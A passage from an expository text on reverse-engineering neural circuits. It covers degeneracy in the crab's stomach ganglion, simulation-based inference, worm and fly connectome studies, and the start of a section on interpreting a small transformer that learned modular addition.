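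The currents also change within one animal. Neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons and synapses respond, make the pyloric circuit produce many different patterns with the same wiring. They can also start a rhythm. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) discusses a 2021 study of the gastric mill circuit by Powell and colleagues, in which either stimulating a neuron that projects into the ganglion or applying a peptide starts the chewing rhythm. A modulator's effect isn't fixed either. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* links a peptide's action on the isolated crab ganglion to the animal's hormones and feeding state. Washing the ganglion in clean salt water therefore removes part of what determines its behaviour.

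The boundary between the gastric mill and pyloric circuits isn't clear. Two neurons, IC and VD, fire in alternation with one of the gastric mill's neurons and also in time with the pyloric rhythm, and Gutierrez and Grashow say that each cell in the ganglion can take part in one or both rhythms. Benster's module-by-module approach would have trouble here because the two circuits share cells in ways that can change.

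### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Prinz and colleagues wanted to know how precisely an animal has to set its currents and synapses to produce a normal pyloric rhythm. They simulated a simplified circuit with one model neuron for the whole pacemaker, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons, leaving out IC and VD. Each model neuron had eight membrane conductances, which measure how much current can flow through each type of channel.

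They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY from an earlier database of almost 1.7 million model neurons, picking ones that behaved like the real cells in isolation. Seven synapses connect the three neurons. The strength of each could be zero or one of several values up to 100 nanosiemens, which is enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost still. The three synapses onto PY had six possible strengths and the other four had five, so the number of circuits was

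5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000.

Simulating and classifying them took a cluster of computers several months.

Many circuits failed in obvious ways, with a neuron that stayed silent, fired without pause or burst only every second cycle. Some produced three phases in the wrong order. Prinz and colleagues could explain two of these from the synapses. The pacemaker's slow inhibition was strong onto LP and weak onto PY, the reverse of the real arrangement, so PY recovered first. Other failures had no obvious cause. In one set of five examples, the circuits had the same synaptic strengths and differed only in their neurons, yet they produced very different patterns. No one could have predicted those patterns from a wiring diagram, even one that included the exact strength of every synapse.

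The circuits had to pass two tests. First, the pacemaker had to stop before LP started, and LP had to start and stop before PY did. Second, each of 15 features of the rhythm, such as the period and the length of each burst, had to be within two standard deviations of its average for the 99 lobsters.

| Circuits | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
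| All 15 features in the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The circuits that passed both tests had very little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of these circuits, and it is also weak in real animals.

Looser criteria would let in more varied circuits, so Prinz and colleagues also tried stricter ones. They picked a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm, and for each rhythm kept only the circuits within 10% of it on all 15 features. That left groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and most of the synapses still varied over the whole range. The pacemaker was more constrained, because the three groups used different versions of it. Its natural period seems to largely determine the rhythm's speed.

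### Inference when many circuits fit

This is degeneracy on a large scale, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to work back from the rhythm to the circuit. Four columns of addition left 16 possible rules for one unit of the adder. Here the rhythm of an ordinary lobster leaves hundreds of thousands of circuits, and those are only the ones on a coarse grid. (Several explanations can likewise fit a single artificial network.)

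Part of the ambiguity comes from how the study summarised the rhythm. Six of the 15 features are the period, the lengths of the three bursts and the delays before LP and PY start. The other nine follow from these by subtraction or division. For example, the gap between the PD and LP bursts is LP's delay minus the length of the PD burst. Six numbers can't determine seven synaptic strengths and three sets of eight conductances, so many circuits could be expected to fit. Their spread over nearly the whole range was much less predictable. A full recording of each neuron's voltage contains more information and would presumably exclude some of them. But burst timing may be most of what matters to the stomach, in which case the animal doesn't need to settle on one of these circuits.

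Degeneracy also undermines the usual practice of averaging measurements from several animals. Suppose a rhythm requires two conductances whose product is 16. One crab has 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. Averaging gives 5 and 5, whose product is 25, so a model built from the averages fails even though both crabs are healthy. Prinz and colleagues point out that averaging treats the differences between animals as experimental noise, when they may be an essential characteristic of the nervous system.

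Some conclusions still hold, including the weakness of the synapse from LP to PY and the balance of fast and slow inhibition, which in the successful circuits tended to match what physiologists had measured. A decoder can recover the principle without knowing the settings of a particular animal, as the winners of the sand mouse contest did.

The settings matter for repair, though, because circuits that behave alike can respond differently when disturbed. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* makes this divergence one of its conditions for calling a system degenerate. A drug that blocks one current might stop the rhythm in one crab and hardly affect it in another. Experimenters can also use these differences to tell the circuits apart. Prinz and colleagues suggest that fewer circuits would pass if they also had to work properly under neuromodulators. It is hard to guess how many this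 would rule out, because modulation may itself tolerate a lot of variation. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) argues that modulation can reliably switch such circuits between rhythms without any change in their connections.

The simulations show which circuits would work, but evolution and development might produce only a small fraction of them in real crabs and lobsters. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs, Selverston and colleagues critically examined the conclusion and questioned whether databases of models are suited to such a question at all. Their caution seems right about the simulations alone, especially as the model was so simplified. The severalfold differences in measured currents are better evidence, because they come from animals. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable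 Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, also tested in the laboratory how far synapses and membrane currents can produce a target activity when the neurons themselves vary.

### Training a network to find the circuits that fit

A grid quickly becomes impossible as the number of parameters grows. Prinz and colleagues kept their grid manageable by using 16 ready-made neurons, so they couldn't vary each membrane conductance separately. The full model has 31 parameters, eight for each neuron and one for each synapse. With five values for each parameter, a grid would contain 5³¹ circuits, or about 4.7 × 10²¹.

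Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, used simulation-based inference instead. The method trains an artificial neural network to work backwards from a simulation's output to the parameters that could have produced it. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain the idea with a ball thrown with the same force each time, but at varying angles and in wind that adds randomness. If the ball lands 13 metres away, the thrower may have used a low angle or a high one, but not one in between. A method that returned a single best angle would miss one of the two answers, and a method that averaged them would return a wrong angle. The method should therefore give a probability for every angle, so that both answers are visible.

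To get it, you first state which angles are plausible before seeing any data. This is the prior distribution. You then draw angles at random from the prior, simulate a throw for each, and record the pairs of angle and distance. An artificial network learns from these pairs to take a distance and return a probability distribution over angles. Training adjusts it to make the average of

−log q(θ | x)

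as small as possible, where θ stands for the parameters, x for the simulated result and q for the probability that the network assigns to the parameters that really produced that result. With enough simulations and a flexible enough network, q approaches the posterior distribution, which is the one that Bayes' rule would give:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) · p(θ).

The term p(x | θ) is the probability of the data x given the parameters θ. Nobody can calculate it for most detailed models of neurons, but running the simulator draws samples from it, and training needs only these samples. The last step is to give the trained network a real measurement.

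Gonçalves and colleagues drew 18.5 million random settings of the crab model's 31 parameters and simulated each one. They trained the network on the 174,000 simulations, under 1% of the total, in which all three neurons burst. The real measurement was a recording from a Jonah crab's ganglion, which they summarised with 18 features. Fifteen were timing features of the same type that Prinz and colleagues had used, and the other three were for excluding simulations whose voltage stayed high for too long.

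The posterior confirmed that most parameters can vary widely. Gonçalves and colleagues then picked two very different settings that both closely matched the recording, and found a continuous path between them through the 31-dimensional space along which the rhythm hardly changed. A step off the path in the worst direction destroyed the rhythm, though it was only about 1/27 as long as the path. If the model is right, a crab could in principle drift from one solution to a very different one over its life without losing the ability to filter its food, provided that its currents changed together.

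The parameters depend on one another, but plotting them one or two at a time doesn't show this. In such plots, nearly every conductance seems free to take nearly any value, and most pairs look uncorrelated. But when Gonçalves and colleagues drew each parameter independently from its own range of good values, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm. They then fixed 29 parameters at values from a working circuit and looked for values of the other two that would still produce the rhythm. Only a narrow band of combinations worked, and the two were often strongly correlated. When they averaged the correlations over 500 working circuits, the strongest were between conductances of the same neuron.

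Some of these compensations match experiments. In all three model neurons, a larger A current, which is a fast potassium current, went with a larger H current. Researchers had already found that making PD and LP neurons produce extra A-current channels also increased their H current. Others had used the dynamic clamp, which injects a computed current into a living neuron as if it had an additional synapse or channel, and found that different combinations of synaptic strength and H current gave similar activity, as in the model. The agreement is only qualitative, but the training data included none of these experiments, so it is a modest test of the model.

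### What the method assumes

Simulation-based inference finds parameters for a mechanism that researchers have already specified. Every simulation of the crab's circuit used the same three neurons, seven synapses and types of current, so the method could not have found a missing neuron or an unknown chemical signal. At best, it can show that a mechanism is inadequate. When Gonçalves and colleagues fitted a general model of potassium channels to 350 published models, the general model failed to reproduce the shape of one response. Fitting it directly did no better, which indicated that the fault was in the model rather than the inference method.

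The network returns probabilities, and it may not find "all parameters consistent with the data" because it can miss a region of good solutions far from the ones it has learned about. Gonçalves and colleagues say that it is hard to rule out such a missed region rigorously, and recommend repeating the training from different starting points. The result also depends on which features of the data are chosen. In a test on a single simulated neuron with eight parameters, the posterior based only on the number of spikes was broad, and it grew narrower and closer to the true values as they added features of the voltage. Some of what looks like degeneracy may therefore disappear with a better record. They also considered it difficult to go much beyond 30 parameters, which is roughly the number in a model of three simplified neurons.

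The experimenters recorded from the crab's ganglion after cutting the nerve fibres that bring modulators into it, so the posterior describes the circuit in only one chemical state. A recording from the same crab with those fibres intact might have produced a different posterior.

### Fewer simulations and better checks

Later work has made the inference easier to trust and reduced the computation it needs. Deistler and colleagues returned to the 31-parameter model with three million simulations and checked whether the stated uncertainty was accurate. A region meant to contain the true parameters 90% of the time should do so in 90% of tests on simulated data, where the true parameters are known. Single networks gave regions that were slightly too small, but the average of five networks passed the test. As in the earlier work, the averaged estimate put almost no limit on each parameter alone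 but tightly limited pairs of parameters when the others were fixed.

Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues (2025), in *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN instead of training a network for the crab. Other researchers had already trained TabPFN on artificial tables of data to predict one column from the rest. Vetter and colleagues gave it a table of simulations and used it to predict the first parameter, then the second given the first, and so on through all 31. They started with 5,000 simulations and added 1,000 in each of 45 rounds, concentrating on settings that looked promising. Only about 1% of random settings give voltages plausible enough to have measurable features, but after fewer than 50,000 simulations, about 99% of the settings the method proposed did. The earlier study had needed 18.5 million simulations.

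A usable rhythm isn't necessarily the right one, so Vetter and colleagues also compared the recording with voltages simulated from the average of the proposed settings. The two matched closely. Averaging parameters can therefore work even in a circuit known for its degeneracy, though nothing guaranteed in advance that it would.

Degeneracy isn't inevitable in models of neurons either. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) reports that the parameters of 400 simulated retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that send signals from the eye to the brain, were recovered accurately. Both simulation-based inference and an ordinary search that improved the parameters step by step succeeded. But the data were analyzed with the same model that generated them. Deistler and colleagues warn that these methods can be sensitive to a mismatch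 between simulator and reality, and some mismatch is certain with real cells.

Most circuits larger than the crab's still contain neurons that nobody has identified, the obstacle that worried Selverston most. *Simulation Based Inference of a Simple Neural Network Structure* (2026) addresses this by simulating an entire network, keeping the spikes of only a few neurons, as in an electrode recording, and comparing these with the data. The method estimates a parameter of the random process assumed to have produced the connections, rather than the connections of one particular animal, because a second experiment on another animal should be able to reproduce that parameter. So far the work has used only simulated spikes, but its intended target is the first relay for smell in the locust's brain.

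## Worm and fly: complete wiring diagrams tested against recordings

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, about ten times as many as the crab's stomach ganglion. Biologists have been able to name each neuron because the same cells appear in every worm. In 1986 it became the first animal with a map of its whole nervous system, which contains about 7,000 synaptic connections according to Discover's *We're This Close To Reverse Engineering A Nervous System* (2023). This makes the worm one of the best test cases for decoding a circuit from its wiring diagram.

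A wiring diagram has not been enough to simulate a whole nervous system. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* that nobody could yet do this for any animal. The best-known attempt, OpenWorm, combined the available wiring data with the physics of swimming, the properties of the worm's muscles and a partial list of its ion channels. Haspel and colleagues thought it lacked experiments designed to measure how the neurons affect one another. Behaviour can't supply those measurements because different sets of interactions between neurons can produce the same behaviour, a property called degeneracy.

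### What the diagram lacks

Units A and C of the four-unit adder are interchangeable on a wiring diagram, because they receive the same signals and both excite S. They differ only in their thresholds, which an anatomist can't see. A short recording would reveal the difference, because A is active far more often than C.

Anatomists can roughly estimate the strength of a connection between two of the worm's neurons by counting the synapses, but they often can't tell whether the connection excites or inhibits. Knowing which genes a neuron uses helps, but it can also mislead. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but its overall effect is to excite AIY because it also releases a peptide. Besides thresholds, the wiring diagram also leaves out how fast signals travel and how connections change with experience.

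Some signals bypass synapses. Neurons release peptides and monoamines (a group that includes serotonin and dopamine), which diffuse through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* compares the neurons that have monoamine receptors with those that receive synapses from monoamine-releasing cells. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* maps possible peptide signals, using gene expression and laboratory tests of which peptide activates which receptor. The resulting network is dense, and biologists have hardly studied several of its hub neurons. Both maps show which signals are possible, but finding out which ones matter requires stimulating neurons.

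### Stimulating the neurons one by one

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for most of the worm's head. They bred worms in which every neuron contained a light-sensitive protein system that activates the cell and an indicator that glows when calcium enters it, a sign of activity. They used other fluorescent colours to identify the neurons. The team held each of 113 worms still and, every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, aimed a laser at one neuron for a third or half of a second and recorded the others.

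The experiment covered 23,433 ordered pairs of a stimulated and a recorded neuron, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head, with one to 59 measurements per pair. Randi and colleagues called a pair functionally connected if the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test, and functionally non-connected if it consistently failed to respond. Many pairs met neither standard. Only 1,310, or 6%, counted as connected, using a threshold chosen so that at most about 5% of these should be false positives.

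A functional connection need not be a direct one, because the signal may pass through other neurons on its way. The shortest wired path between functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps. To compare the results with the anatomy, the researchers therefore needed a model that followed signals along every path. They simulated the network with synapse counts as strengths, signs estimated from gene expression, and standard assumptions about timing. They then fitted a line through the origin,

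measured response = m × predicted response,

and calculated how well it accounted for the differences between pairs:

R² = 1 − Σ(measured − fitted)² / Σ(measured − average)².

A perfect prediction gives an R² of 1. Here R² was below 0, so guessing the same average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

The diagram still has some predictive value. Neurons with a direct synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart, and pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But a large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse were functionally non-connected, and some pairs with almost no predicted response had a strong measured response.

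One possible cause of the mismatch was that the strengths and signs of the connections were guesses. When the researchers instead fitted them to their own measurements, without adding any connections to the diagram, the agreement improved but remained poor.

Another reason for the mismatch was signalling outside the synapses. The team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein that neurons need to release peptides and monoamines from packets called dense-core vesicles. The clearest case was RID, a neuron with only a few weak outgoing synapses. Stimulating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three neuron types, URX, ADL and AWB, where the anatomy predicted none. In the mutants these responses were weaker or absent. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and the shortest wired routes from RID to them rely on single contacts found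 in only one of four mapped worms.

A search through all the pairs found 53 that were connected in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these may communicate entirely outside synapses. Their signals were about as fast as those of the other pairs, and some took less than a second. The peptides in these pairs seem to act more like ordinary transmitters, although peptides are usually thought of as slow modulators, like the ones that adjust the crab's rhythms.

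The mutants' responses agreed with the anatomy better than those of normal worms did, but still poorly. Much of the mismatch between wiring and signal flow must therefore have causes other than this extrasynaptic signalling, such as wrong assumptions in the model, noise in the measurements, or how individual neurons respond to their inputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) goes further than the evidence when it attributes the mismatch to extrasynaptic signalling.

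The rules could explain some of the silent synapses. A unit that fires only when two inputs are active together won't respond to either one alone, so both of its synapses would look silent when neurons are stimulated one at a time. The responses also varied from trial to trial, sometimes in sign. Randi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the worm's changing state and history and to differences between animals. Averaging such trials can hide a real effect, as it would hide the effect of x on S in the adder.

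The atlas was better than the wiring at predicting which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. To make these predictions, the researchers calculated a kernel for each pair with a response, which specifies how much the first neuron's activity at each past moment contributes to the second neuron's activity now. Synapse counts predicted joint activity badly, the anatomical model did somewhat better, and the kernels did best, particularly when the simulation drove a chosen set of six neurons. The researchers tested the predictions on different worms from the ones they used to measure the kernels, so the atlas must contain more than noise.

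However, worms carrying the full set of added genes crawled at only 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and they couldn't crawl at all during the experiment. Inhibition is also hard to detect in a neuron that is already quiet, so the measured share of functional connections that were inhibitory, 11%, is probably an underestimate. Even so, the atlas has given modellers a better standard to test against. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates each neuron of a simulated movement circuit in turn and compares the resulting map with the one from real worms.

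### Measuring every neuron's rule

Haspel and colleagues propose to go further and measure the input-output function of every neuron in the worm, the rule that turns the activity of all the cells acting on a neuron into its own activity. Kording, who had studied the microprocessor with Jonas, is one of the 37 people who signed the proposal, which repeatedly makes the comparison with a chip. The worm's wiring diagram, like a chip's netlist, shows how the parts are connected, but the rule for each neuron is still missing.

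Recording the worm's natural activity won't reveal them, because two neurons may be active together without either affecting the other. Experimenters would have to stimulate neurons singly and in combination. In the proposal, narrow channels deliver paralysed worms to a microscope ten at a time, and a single microscope could process about 50,000 worms a year. Haspel and colleagues consider this clearly sufficient for measuring the effects of stimulating every pair of neurons, of which they count about 90,000.

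To avoid aiming a laser at individual cells, they suggest breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive to light, so that one flash would activate about two random neurons per worm. This seems workable for pairs. With 50,000 worms a year, any particular pair would be light-sensitive in about 50,000/150², or 2.2, of them, though often along with a third neuron. But the expected number for any particular triple is 50,000/150³, or about 0.015, so a year's work would miss nearly all the triples. The same experiment on S in the adder would reveal every row of its table except the one in which x, y and the carry are all 1, so the experimenter couldn't tell whether S responds to an odd total or to exactly one active input.

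The proposal's claim that the method can "sample all combinations of presynaptic neurons" is hard to accept as it stands, because a neuron with 20 inputs has more than a million on-off combinations. The plan can succeed only if most neurons follow rules simple enough to infer from a small sample.

The proposal also notes that a neuron's rule depends on the state of the whole animal, but it suggests using a drug to quieten the nervous system so that a signal doesn't spread through intermediate cells and obscure the direct effect. Rules measured in a quiet, paralysed worm may not apply when it is crawling or feeding. The crab's ganglion presents the same difficulty, since cutting off its modulators changes the rhythm.

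For Haspel and colleagues, a simulation succeeds if a group of perhaps 1,000 simulated worms, with parameters drawn from the measured variation between animals, responds to any stimulus in the same way as a group of real worms. The simulated worms should crawl, feed, defecate, lay eggs and mate, but need not learn. The measurements so far cover only the easiest part of this. The atlas gives average responses to single stimulations, mostly in the head, whereas Haspel and colleagues call for measuring the combined effects of several inputs throughout the body.

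Even a perfect simulation would be only a starting point for decoding. As with the adder, someone could know every rule without knowing what the circuit computes. The proposal acknowledges this, and under its plan researchers would find the operations by experimenting on the simulated worm, where they could remove a neuron or a single ion channel with almost no effort.

### Predicting the fly's activity from wiring and a task

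The fruit fly has about 130,000 neurons, far too many for this kind of census. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) assumed that the circuit they were studying detects motion, then searched for neuron properties that would let it do so instead of measuring those properties.

Their model covers the first stages of the fly's visual system. The wiring repeats in columns, roughly one for each facet of the eye, so the team could assemble a large circuit from small mapped pieces. It contains 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The voltage V of each neuron follows the equation

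τ · dV/dt = −V + V₀ + light + Σ α · s · n · max(Vⱼ, 0),

where the sum runs over the neurons j that send it signals. The number of synapses n comes from the wiring diagram, and the sign s, which is +1 or −1, comes from data on transmitters and receptors. The light term applies only to the photoreceptors. That leaves the neuron's time constant τ, its resting voltage V₀ and the strength α of a single synapse. Since the team assumed that neurons of the same type share these values, the entire model has only 734 unknown numbers. Without the wiring diagram it would have had well over a million.

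Lappalainen and colleagues found the 734 numbers by training the model on video clips. They adjusted the numbers until a second network could determine, from the simulated neurons' activity, how each part of the image was moving. The second network received only the neurons' current activity. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, so the fly model had to make that comparison.

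They trained 50 models from different starting points, without using any recordings of neural activity, and compared the ten that performed best with 26 earlier studies of real flies. For 32 cell types, experimenters had established whether the cell responds more strongly when the light brightens or when it dims. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect the direction of moving edges, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones, and that the cells that give them input do not.

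The trained models also suggest how T4 cells detect the direction of motion. A T4 cell that prefers upward motion receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the visual field and delayed inhibition from above. An edge moving up excites the cell before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, but because the inhibition is delayed, it arrives with the excitation and weakens the response. Recordings from real T4 cells had already pointed to this arrangement.

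To find out which ingredients mattered, the team trained or built other versions with less information.

| Information in the model | Preference for bright or dark | Whether T4 and T5 detect motion | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and the motion task | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random values for the unknowns | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Connections, signs and the task, but no synapse counts | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |

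The preferences for bright or dark seem to follow almost entirely from the wiring and the signs, since random values for everything else were good enough. The score of 32 out of 32 is therefore weaker evidence for the assumed task than the directions are.

Even the wiring and the task together leave some ambiguity. For the upward-preferring T4 cells, the 50 models fell into three groups. The cells preferred upward motion in one group (average error on the motion task 5.297), preferred downward motion in another (5.316), and had no preference in the third (5.357). The upward group is correct and had the lowest error, but its error was less than half a percent below the downward group's. One recording from a real cell of this type would show which group is correct. It would also settle the properties of two of the cell's input types, Mi4 and Mi9, whose preferences for bright and dark are swapped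 in the downward group.

Lappalainen and colleagues predicted the recordings from the wiring and an assumed task, whereas decoding means inferring the task from the wiring and the recordings. They could assume the task because decades of research had already shown that the circuit detects motion. For a circuit with an unknown purpose, an investigator would have to guess several tasks, train a model on each, and see which model best predicted the recordings. This could work, though a model trained on the wrong task might still correctly predict properties that the wiring alone determines, such as the preference for bright or dark. Real circuits may also perform several tasks at once, and this part of the fly's brain does more than detect motion.

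The method is still a good source of hypotheses about parts of a circuit that nobody has recorded. Based on the models, five other cell types may respond to moving bright edges. One of these, TmY3, receives no input from the known motion detectors, so it may belong to a separate pathway.

Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, works from structure to operation, as a decoder would want to. He traced the connections of six other cell types in the same region and worked out which part of the visual field each would respond to. He predicted that they detect the local orientation of lines and edges and help the fly to recognise shapes, which still needs testing in real flies. He relied on existing knowledge of what an orientation detector looks like, just as someone who knows about adders could search a chip for one.

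The wiring diagram of the whole fly brain can suggest where to divide the problem. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* finds that small, independent groups of neurons best describe the activity that the wiring should produce, and that stimulating one group would have little effect outside it, even though most pairs of neurons in the fly are only a few synapses apart. If this is right, experimenters could study the groups separately. But this is a prediction from anatomy, and the worm results are a reason not to trust such predictions until someone has stimulated the neurons.

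### How many units to record

The fly model succeeded without recordings partly because the fly's wiring is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated a trained network as the real circuit, gave a second network the same connections but not their strengths, and trained it on the same task. Then they measured how closely the responses of matching neurons in the two networks correlated. When each network had 10% of the possible connections, the median correlation was 0.85. At 80% it fell to 0.38, because a dense network has more unknown strengths and so more ways of doing the task. Adding even a noisy estimate of the strengths raised the median correlation above 0.9 at every density.

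Where the wiring is unknown, investigators have to rely more on recordings. In *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks From Many Partial Recordings*, Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019) asked how many units an investigator needs to record at once. They also used digit-recognising networks, one with four hidden layers of 128 units and one with seven layers of 128 to 512. They simulated an experimenter who can observe all the output units but only some of the units in one hidden layer, and switches to a different random selection several times. A separate program learned to predict the outputs from the observed units. It replaced each missing value with that unit's average, which worked better than a more sophisticated method.

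To make the comparison fair, the total amount of data was kept roughly constant, so recording more units meant recording each for less time. With ten selections, observing about 20% of a layer was nearly as good as observing all of it. Smaller selections could also work if there were many of them, but a single small selection did not work.

This is encouraging for neuroscientists, who will be recording small samples of large brains for a long time. But it depends on redundancy, and the adder has none. Someone who records only A and C can't predict S in the three quarters of steps when A is active and C is silent, because the column total may be 1 or 2. Three recordings, of S with A and B, with A and C, and with B and C, would be enough, because together they contain every correlation that a linear regression needs to find S = A − B + C. The same method fails with x, y and the carry, because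 no two of them help to predict S. Combining partial recordings works well when the units' effects add together, but it can fail completely when they don't.

Arani and colleagues also tried the method on a monkey, predicting the speed of its hand from 172 neurons in a brain area involved in planning movements. The predictions improved with every increase in the number of neurons and showed no sign of levelling off. The digit networks may be a poor guide to brains, because recognising ten digits is easy and doesn't need many independent signals.

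Their definition of success is also weak for a decoder, because they count a system as understood if a program can predict its output with a small error. A program that does this for a digit-recognition network has learned to copy the last few layers, but we still don't know how the network recognises a 7.

### Are single neurons simple?

Much of the pessimism about decoding comes from the number of rules that a neuron could follow, but the neurons that Lynn studied mostly behave like smooth threshold units. His model gives the probability that a neuron fires as

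P = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ),

where each x is 1 if an input neuron is active and 0 if not, and σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. A neuron with 20 on-off inputs then needs only 21 numbers, instead of a table with more than a million entries. If most of the worm's neurons are like this, Haspel's programme becomes much more realistic, because experimenters could estimate the numbers without trying every combination of inputs.

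Lynn measures a neuron's variability by its entropy, which is the uncertainty about whether it will be active at a given moment. A neuron that is active half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is active a tenth of the time has 0.47. The share explained by the model is

(S_total − S_model) / S_total,

where S_model is the uncertainty that remains once the model has used the inputs. To choose the inputs, he starts with the neuron that reduces the uncertainty most, then adds the next most useful, and so on. He stops when the model correctly predicts how often the neuron is active together with every other neuron in the recording. For the median neuron in the mouse hippocampus, the first input explains 17% of the variability, and 15 inputs explain half. Randomly chosen inputs explain almost nothing until nearly the whole population is included. By then the model is probably fitting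 noise, which is why he needs a stopping rule.

Lynn also found a great deal of redundancy, and could remove most of a neuron's inputs from the fitted model before its predictions got worse. This agrees with what Arani's group found in artificial networks, and suggests that a modest sample of neurons can predict the activity of another neuron in the same area. The sample may still fail to predict what the animal does, as in the earlier example of the monkey's hand.

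The main weakness is that the inferred inputs predict a neuron's activity well but may not cause it. Many hippocampal neurons are active when the animal is in a particular place, and these mice were running along a virtual track. Two neurons that prefer the same spot will predict each other well even if neither affects the other. Lynn acknowledges that the inferred connections may partly reflect unobserved common causes like this. The recordings were also slow. In the visual cortex, the microscope took one picture every two-thirds of a second, long enough for signals to cross many synapses, and the model relates neurons within the same picture. A simple rule relating activity summed over that time may hide complicated processing.

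Researchers can test whether the inferred inputs are real causes in the worm, because the model needed few inputs for each neuron and most neurons in the worm's head can now be stimulated individually. If activating a neuron's inferred inputs changes its activity as the weights predict, they are probably real causes. If it doesn't, the model has only found neurons that tend to be active together. The experiment could also help identify the source of the variability that the model leaves unexplained, which may be combinations of inputs, peptides, or noise. The entropy calculation can't separate these possibilities, because estimating the true remaining uncertainty would require far more data than any recording contains.

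Accurate models of every neuron may not produce an accurate model of the circuit. Lynn fitted each neuron to the recorded activity of the others, so an error in one prediction never affected the next. He suggests wiring the fitted neurons together into a recurrent network, in which each would instead receive the others' simulated activity. If the prediction for each of the 128 neurons in the worm recording were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, the network would have only about a 28% chance of getting every neuron right in a single step. Redundancy might correct these errors or feedback might amplify them, and only running the network would show which happens.

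## Small transformers that add on a clock face

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a trained neural network's weights and activity, all of which they can read, to try to recover the algorithm it has learned. One of the most closely studied cases is a network that adds. Unlike von Neumann's adder, which was designed, it learned how to add during training.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. In modular addition, the inputs a and b run from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. The odd-total rule for the adder's unit S is the case p = 2. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, which gives 12,769 input pairs.

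Their network was a one-layer transformer with roughly 226,000 weights, a tiny version of the kind of network behind today's language models. It receives a, b and an equals sign, and looks up a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each symbol. An attention layer then combines the lists for a and b, using weights that can depend on a and b. Each of 512 neurons then takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Finally, the network uses the neurons' outputs to calculate a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and predicts the answer with the highest score.

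Nanda and colleagues trained the transformer on 30% of the number pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it abruptly began to get the other pairs right too, so it must have learned a rule by then. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

### Why the activity looked meaningless

Suppose a unit's activity follows a wave that goes through 42 cycles as *a* runs from 0 to 112. For *a* = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, its values are 1, −0.69, −0.04, 0.75, −1.00 and 0.63. Its tuning curve, plotted against *a*, is jagged. The unit doesn't respond more strongly to large numbers, even numbers or any particular range of numbers.

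The answer scores are even less informative. For any a, each of the 113 answers is correct for exactly one b. If the network treats all pairs alike, an answer's score averaged over b is therefore the same for every a, and its tuning curve is flat, as S's was for x and y.

A Fourier transform makes the pattern visible by measuring how much of each frequency a list of values contains. For frequency k, you multiply each value by a wave that has k cycles over the whole list, and add up the products. If the list contains that wave, most of the products have the same sign and the total is large. Otherwise they cancel. In symbols,

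F(k) = Σ f(a) · e^(−2πi·ka/p),

where the sum runs over all values of a, and the complex exponential handles a cosine and a sine wave together.

A list of 113 numbers can contain 56 different frequencies. Only six had a noticeable size in the network's embeddings, and only five of these (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered in the later layers. The 128 numbers for each symbol therefore mostly encoded ten values, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this is possible because a shared set of waves can represent the whole table for modular addition, even though its p × p entries look separate.

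### Adding by turning

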